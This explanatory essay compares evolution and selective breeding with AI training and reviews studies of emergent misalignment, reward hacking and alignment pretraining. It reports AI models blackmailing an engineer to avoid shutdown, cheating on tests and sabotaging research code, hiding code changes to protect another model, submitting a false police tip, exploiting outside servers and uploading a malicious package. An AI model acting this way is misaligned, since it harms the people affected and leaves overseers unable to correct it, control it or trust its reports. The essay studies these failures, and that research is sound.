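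where θ and η are again the parameters and the learning rate, π is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and R is the reward that followed. The reward scales the size of the update, much as fitness measures the strength of selection. So we have no more reason to expect a network to want reward than to expect a moth to want fitness. This supports Sotala's view that we should look at which behaviour the process strengthened. It doesn't tell us which drives produced that behaviour, and CoinRun showed that this can matter a lot.

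### Genes, brains and parameters

Pope (2022) argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that evolution is the wrong comparison because selection affected people's values only indirectly. It changed genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each brain then learned its own values from experience. Gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter of the network.

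Pope prefers to compare training with learning during a human life. Someone who grows up enjoying dogs usually keeps caring about them, and Pope doesn't expect such a person to exterminate dogs after becoming very powerful. There are also billions of human lives to study, but only one case of a species evolving human intelligence. In 2022 Pope gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight in predicting how AI systems' values will relate to their training, and evolution about 4 percent. Pope later shifted much of the weight to machine learning experiments.

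Human learning doesn't produce people who simply pursue reward, either. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member. Pope accepts that this is a mismatch between the training signal and the resulting values, but thinks the values people acquire are still closely related to what they found rewarding.

I think Pope's best argument is that no early human had the idea of genetic fitness, so none could value it for its own sake, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. A language model does have concepts such as human welfare, so training could lead it to value such things.

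Wei Dai is less hopeful in a comment on Pope's essay, arguing that evolution produced drives that were easy enough to instil and good enough at the time, over millions or billions of attempts and with little chance that one failure would ruin everything. Belrose replies that drives such as love and hunger are easy to learn because people get frequent feedback on them, and takes this as evidence that instilling values is easy. But some people care about the very distant future or want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Wei Dai doubts that these values are as easy to instil, since even philosophers disagree about what they require.

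Another commenter defends evolution as evidence about what happens to values when a mind becomes vastly more capable. People differ little in intelligence compared with the range from insects to humans, so individual lives provide less evidence about this.

A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* accepts that gradient descent differs from natural selection but says the lesson is the same, because the concept of fitness appears nowhere in our motives. Pope's argument weakens that lesson, because the reason it gives for the concept's absence doesn't apply to a network that has already learned the concept its developers care about.

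### Eight billion people

Humans look like a success by the standard of fitness itself. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell compares us with a typical species of great ape and finds that we have done more than 10,000 times as well. On this view, it doesn't matter that people use condoms or think about things other than their genes. Cannell adds that if high intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants.

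Commenters object that selection favours genes that become relatively more common, not genes that make a species numerous. Suppose gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the opposite. If the environment can support only a limited population, A spreads and B disappears, even if A eventually drives the species extinct. People who choose to have two children instead of ten give up an enormous gain in the relative frequency of their genes.

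Cannell replies that the exact measure doesn't matter because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that a mismatch in goals must lead to disaster. But most human population growth happened while sex and the other old drives still led to big families. Women now have a little over two children on average, compared with about five in the early 1960s. So today's population of eight billion is better evidence of how those drives worked before contraception was cheap than of how they work now.

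The absence of ruins adds little evidence. We know of only one species that developed advanced technology, and as Cannell acknowledges, we could only have found ourselves in a species that survived. A single case selected this way is compatible with almost any failure rate.

### Testing for unfamiliar conditions

Evolution could not prepare human drives for future conditions, but MacAskill points out that AI developers can at least try to prepare AI systems for them. They can watch a system in many situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can shape it more precisely than selection shapes an animal, and partly examine its inner workings. They can also train it not to seek power, whereas evolution often rewarded power-seeking.

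Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replies in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that these tools seem very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He also restates the argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to produce a mixture of drives that add up to success in training. Today's models show signs of such mixtures, and developers often fix the visible symptom without understanding its cause. For example, a model may behave well until a user switches to Portuguese.

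That example partly supports MacAskill, because someone noticed the problem. Developers could add Portuguese to the training data, much as placing the coin randomly in a few levels largely fixed CoinRun. But testers can only try conditions they think of and can create.

The hardest condition to create is a real opportunity to take power. A capable system may recognise a fake one, and handing over real power gradually isn't a good test either. One critic compares it to giving battalions one at a time to a rebellious general, who can behave well until he has enough to rebel.

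MacAskill has put the risk of catastrophe at 1 to 10 percent and doesn't think testing makes AI safe. The disagreement is about whether testing, along with help from earlier AI systems, reduces the risk substantially or is almost certainly not enough. Human evolution provides little evidence on this because it involved no testing.

### Producing human values a second time

Some optimists use the same comparison to argue that, however badly selection was aimed, it did produce human values, so perhaps a similar process could produce them again. One critic answers that a similar process would probably produce some values, but we shouldn't expect them to match ours, just as we shouldn't expect a second bullet from the same gun to hit the first.

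Nobody chose human values as a target in advance, and creatures with different values would probably have approved of their own just as much. On the fitness landscape of the bacterial enzyme DHFR, populations usually reached some high peak but rarely one chosen in advance, and the same may be true of values. We can't tell how repeatable the outcome is because human values come from a single lineage. Even a close repeat might produce AI systems that care about one another the way people care about people, which wouldn't necessarily help us.

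A better version of the claim starts with individuals, billions of whom have learned values that others can recognise, despite very different experiences. Pope's explanation is that a person's values are a compromise among many fairly simple learned drives, so none of the drives has to be exactly right. A supporter of this theory imagines altering a person's brain so that it finds scuttling spiders rewarding instead of small fluffy animals. The original person and the altered version could probably still get along, perhaps by making room for both spiders and rabbits.

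But nearly all these people have much the same reward system, so they show how reliable learning is when that system is in place. They don't show that developers could build an equivalent, or how much of the system developers could safely leave out. Researchers also disagree about which brain signals should count as reward.

### Selective breeding and the Siberian foxes

Breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because breeders choose what to select for. Parents cannot choose their child's reward system, and that system can make bullying or cheating feel good. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development to domestication. People can select AI systems for traits such as docility, so competition between systems need not produce the selfish drives common in wild animals. Boudry and Friederich do see a grave danger if AI systems ever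 "go feral" and start reproducing without human supervision.

In the best-known breeding experiment, begun in Siberia in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected foxes only for how they reacted to people. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the work, reported in 1999 that the experimenters typically let no more than 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females breed. The friendliest foxes, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, made up 18 percent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by 1999. Some foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which nobody had selected for.

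Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in 2020 that the foxes weren't wild at the start. Their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, and photographs from the 1920s already show tame foxes with white patches. This undermines the popular story that selection for friendliness turned wild foxes into something like dogs within a few decades, but not the result that selection made these foxes much friendlier. The experimenters also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile.

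The criticism arguably makes the experiment a better comparison for AI, since developers don't start from scratch either. Post-training starts with a network already trained on human writing.

How far can selection move a trait? Picking the best of 1,024 animals takes 10 bits of selection. If the trait is normally distributed, the best animal will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Its offspring won't inherit all of that advantage. Breeders predict the response with

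R = h²S,

where S is the parents' average advantage, R the offspring's, and h² the heritability, meaning the share of variation that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. Trut estimated that genes account for about 35 percent of the variation in how the foxes react to people. With a heritability of 0.35, the offspring of two best-of-1,024 parents would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average.

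Measurement error reduces this further. If half the variation in test scores is error, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000, the top scorer's true friendliness is only about 2.3 standard deviations above average. If the heritability of true friendliness is 0.35, the offspring's true friendliness is about 0.8 standard deviations above average.

Milder selection can achieve more if breeders repeat it. If they choose the top 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females, the parents average about 1.7 standard deviations above the original mean, and their offspring about 0.6. If heritability and variation stayed constant, ten generations would raise the average by 6 standard deviations, to a level that only about one animal in a billion would have reached at the start.

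One optimistic argument applies the same arithmetic to people. The most caring of 1,024 people is far more caring than average, so it takes only 10 bits of selection to find someone like that. If developers had 1,024 networks that varied as much as people do, they could pick the best and copy it exactly, avoiding the loss that imperfect heritability causes in breeding. But they would still have to measure how caring each network was, and an AI system may understand which answers will get it selected, whereas a fox can't work out that licking a hand will get it a mate. Selection would also fail if none of the 1,024 networks cared about people at all.

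Breeders can also get unwanted problems along with the trait they chose. People bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs struggle to breathe as a result. And no one has bred an animal more intelligent than its breeder. If a dog that loved its owner became far more intelligent than people, it might design a better owner who always had time to play.

### Which inferences survive

Human evolution establishes that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want other things. One example is enough, even though evolution differs from gradient descent, and the CoinRun network is another. The human case also shows that drives can serve the original criterion well in one set of conditions and stop serving it when new options appear.

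We can't infer from human evolution how likely AI systems are to end up with unacceptable values, or how far their values will be from what developers intended. Early humans had no concept of fitness for selection to strengthen, and nobody was testing or correcting them. These differences from AI training affect the size of the mismatch, so we can't conclude from humans' use of contraception that an AI catastrophe is nearly certain.

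The optimistic inferences are no stronger. A large human population doesn't show that drives stay useful after people gain control over their effects, and the fact that human values appeared once doesn't make them likely to appear again. The fox experiment shows that people can move behaviour a long way in a chosen direction if the animals vary in that behaviour and the test measures it well, but it doesn't show what a friendly fox would do if it no longer needed people. Gillen's premises about hidden complications are claims about what developers can detect and correct, so they need evidence from AI systems themselves.

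## What training for values has reached in language models

Researchers can train several copies of one language model on slightly different data and see what else changes, which nobody can do with a species. They can measure how a model behaves both on average and in conditions unlike its training. Its values are harder to measure because different motives can produce the same answers.

### Emergent misalignment

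In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests. In each example the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. The model then also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning clearly contrary to what its developers intended. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

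*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code that users had requested for teaching had this effect, so insecure code alone can't have caused it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the context mattered, because someone who secretly supplies faulty code is probably malicious, while someone who supplies it for a class is not.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication had not expected emergent misalignment. The paper reproduced it in models from three families, some with only 0.5 billion parameters. Training a rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. The adapter adds the product of two lists of numbers to one of the network's tables of weights, so for a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

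### Why the bad behaviour spreads

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn only to give bad medical advice, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Both fit the training data, just as two goals fitted the training levels in CoinRun. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Efficiency is how far the loss falls for a given amount of change to the parameters, and stability is how little the loss rises when researchers disturb the parameters at random. To get the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues had to add a KL penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

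This is fairly direct evidence of which solutions gradient descent tends to find. A pretrained network probably already has some concept of harmful behaviour, and restricting that concept to medicine takes extra information. Harm in all subjects may therefore be the simpler change to learn, even though it sounds like the larger one. If so, this is the usual bias towards simple functions, where what counts as simple depends on pretraining.

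Zhang and colleagues looked for an easier way to reach the narrow solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the learning rate during training. None gave clearly better behaviour outside finance at a similar or lower training loss. This result rules out only remedies that change how the search proceeds, not those that change its objective, as the KL penalty does.

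They also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Part of the misalignment may therefore occur because any new training undoes some of a model's earlier safety training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is less general than it looks. They fine-tuned several models on harmful advice or insecure code, then tested them on 822 prompts that allowed a harmful answer. They had already measured how similarly the original models represented each prompt and the training data. The further a prompt was from the training data by this measure, the less harmful the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because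 they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the network layer that gave the best result.

Presenting the same training content in a different format, for example as code instead of advice, also reduced broad misalignment, by 52.5 percent on average. Li and colleagues then compared how training changed the networks' internal activity. In one model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice shifted it in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. So there is no single direction for "evil" that every harmful dataset strengthens. The solution that gradient descent tends to find is broader than the training data but still depends on them.

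Standard tests can miss misalignment that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good chat answers, then asked the model the same questions with and without an instruction to format its answer as Python code, a format that resembled the insecure examples.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
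| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

If 1 request in 1,000 had the code format, the 20 percent mix would add about 0.02 percentage points to GPT-4o's average rate of misaligned answers, so a developer who looked at the average would see almost nothing wrong.

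Good data reduced misalignment more when it came after the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of good chat. Afterwards, 0.41 percent of its answers in the code format were misaligned, still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

### When the training data are good

If a model generalises from a few bad actions to a bad character, it might also generalise from a few good actions to a good one. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They first trained it to be helpful without any safety training, after which more than 90 percent of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained copies of this model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to one kind of harmful request, either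 harassment or illegal acts.

The copies became safer on a benchmark covering many kinds of harm, including kinds the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Even the least successful copy gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. But the benchmark counts refusals as safe, so a model could score well by refusing anything that looked suspicious.

A second test is harder to explain that way. The good responses had followed one of four short constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue or obedience to humans. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the copies whether they would make various statements about ethics. A copy trained on consequentialist responses to harassment, for example, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones. The pattern was weaker for obedience. The copies had picked up some of the outlook behind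 the responses they were trained on, at least in their self-reports.

Training a model on a good value can also have unwanted side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study how training on one value affects others, they took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and tested each copy on all 66 in situations where two values conflicted.

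Let a be the model's score for some value before training on a different one, and a′ its score afterwards. The effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

If training for courage raises the honesty score from 0.6 to 0.7, it closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so G is 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45, G is −0.25.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.45. No symmetrical measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on courage may affect honesty differently from how training on honesty affects courage. Values are therefore linked inside a model, as people hoping for a short description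 of human values would like, but developers can't tell from a list of values which ones will change together.

### Drift back towards pretraining

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so its effects may be easier to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Jiaming Ji and colleagues found that further training quickly weakens a model's post-trained behaviour until the model is close to its pretrained behaviour, after which it changes much more slowly. They call this elasticity, and found that it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

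Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found another weakness in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few word fragments of an answer. This is often enough, because a model that has begun with "I can't help" will usually continue with a refusal, even without safety training. But later in an answer the trained model differs little from the original one, so if it has started to comply with a harmful request, little makes it stop. Training on answers that start to comply and then turn into refusals extended the protection to later parts of the answer.

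Anthropic found a related problem in Claude 4. In a fictional test, the model worked for a company that planned to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior mostly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats, but in the test the model could read email and take actions by itself. They argue that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect, and the science fiction in its pretraining data has many AI systems that resist being switched off.

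They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, since safety training had shaped the Claude character specifically. They also considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but this seems less likely because reinforcement learning made models behave better in these tests, even without the new remedies.

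### Describing good AI in pretraining data

If models fall back on their pretraining, developers could try to improve it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, they added invented articles, stories and papers, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

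The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to a system with its own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
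| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first column overstates how far the training generalized, because Tice and colleagues had written about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each of those questions. The second column is better evidence, and there the good documents still cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad ones made no difference.

The benefit lasted through post-training. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time and the model with good documents 9 percent. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the improvement. The documents lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

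Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. So training on such documents doesn't always make a model behave badly. The questions measure which of two written options a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model would do over hours of work.

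Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit in Anthropic's models. After they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, none of which dealt with blackmail, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In separate experiments, the improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

### Reward hacking and the framing of a task

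Training on insecure code or invented documents is artificial, but models can also learn bad behaviour from ordinary training. A model asked to write a program may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, a case of Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that one such trick can grow into a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards.

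In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had given a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's production training where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that no one had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. Safety training with ordinary chats then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when using tools.

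When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but much less of the other bad behaviour followed. This resembles the earlier result with insecure code requested for teaching, where the same action had different effects depending on what it implied about the assistant.

Suppose training works a little like inferring who wrote the answers, starting with a 1 percent chance that the author is malicious and a 99 percent chance that the author is well-meaning. If a malicious author would cheat half the time and a well-meaning one only 0.5 percent of the time, one case of cheating raises the chance of malice to about 50 percent. If the instructions allow cheating and both would cheat half the time, the chance stays at 1 percent. Real training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows how one sentence of context could change what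 a model learns from the same action.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such framing can leave some misalignment in place. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, as in the original study, but when the questions also mentioned preparing a class, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

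In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made wrong answers acceptable. When they repeated the instruction in unrelated conversations, 21.6 percent of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. The second setup is closer to Anthropic's, since reinforcement learning also uses a model's own answers. Adding written reasoning to the examples also reduced misalignment, but neither change eliminated it. These were small supervised experiments, so they don't show how much misalignment remains in production models.

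### Explaining values instead of listing rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution that it uses in training Claude. The document describes two ways to guide a model, by giving it clear rules or by cultivating good judgment. Anthropic mostly chooses judgment and explains the reasons for the behaviour it asks for, but it keeps firm rules for a few very dangerous cases. It also asks Claude to put a high priority on not undermining human oversight, because training may have given the model flawed values that nobody has noticed.

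One reason it gives for preferring judgment is that narrow training can affect behavior more broadly, as in emergent misalignment. For example, developers might train a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation becomes emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might learn the rule, or it might learn that it is the sort of assistant that cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

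Kutasov and colleagues ran the closest available test of this choice. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Then they trained it on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
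| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on examples of good actions alone helped little, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. These examples were quite unlike the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios similar to the test. They also produced the best overall result on a broader test of misaligned behaviour.

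Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results are consistent with that, but they changed more than the reasons. To get more ethical reasoning, they told the model that wrote the examples to respect rules, be open and leave final decisions to humans, which could also have improved the examples in other ways. For the advice examples, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, which could have changed both the advice and the explanation. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. To test the constitution's approach directly, researchers could train one model on a list of rules and another on the same rules with reasons, using equally careful examples.

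The study also shows why a good test score can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of zero on the fictional scenarios. But even if a model never fails in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, or 3,000 failures in a million similar situations. Such a test sets no limit on the failure rate in other kinds of situations.

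### Behaviour on the real internet

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The police said the tip went into spam and never reached investigators.

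Anthropic disclosed this in October along with other cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude models had also exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a paywall. The company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

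The false tip illustrates the weakness of lists of rules. Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A person with ordinary judgment wouldn't have needed a rule against inventing evidence about a murder. The incident doesn't test the new constitution, though, because Haiku 4.5 is an older model. It and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained directly on scenarios like the blackmail test. That training wasn't enough to prevent the false tip, although one incident can't show that the training caused it.

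More capable models have had similar problems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had shown two recurring faults, with varying severity, in several cybersecurity incidents the company had investigated. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public site that supplies most Python software.

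If a model sincerely believes it is in a simulation, we can infer less from a harmful action about how it would treat real people. But a model that overlooks evidence because it would stop the model from finishing its task can't be trusted to respect people whenever they are real. Better knowledge of right and wrong wouldn't necessarily correct this, because the model makes the mistake earlier, when it decides what is happening.

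Being willing to cause harm to complete a task is also different from having a lasting hidden goal. In an April 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe the model had dangerous coherent goals but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks. The October cases mostly fit that description, because the models worked around whatever blocked their assigned task. One would expect this behavior if training had rewarded finishing tasks more consistently than showing restraint.

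Other behaviour fits it less well. In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic describes models from several developers that acted against a user's instructions in test scenarios by altering records or hiding changes to code, for example to protect another model. The scenarios were constructed, so they show that models can act this way but not how often they do.

Researchers can't yet read a model's values directly, and asking the model only partly makes up for this. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on the constitution what Claude thinks about various questions, then repeated the questions with "you" in place of "Claude". The answers differed, even for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that had fully adopted the character in the constitution would have given the same answers.
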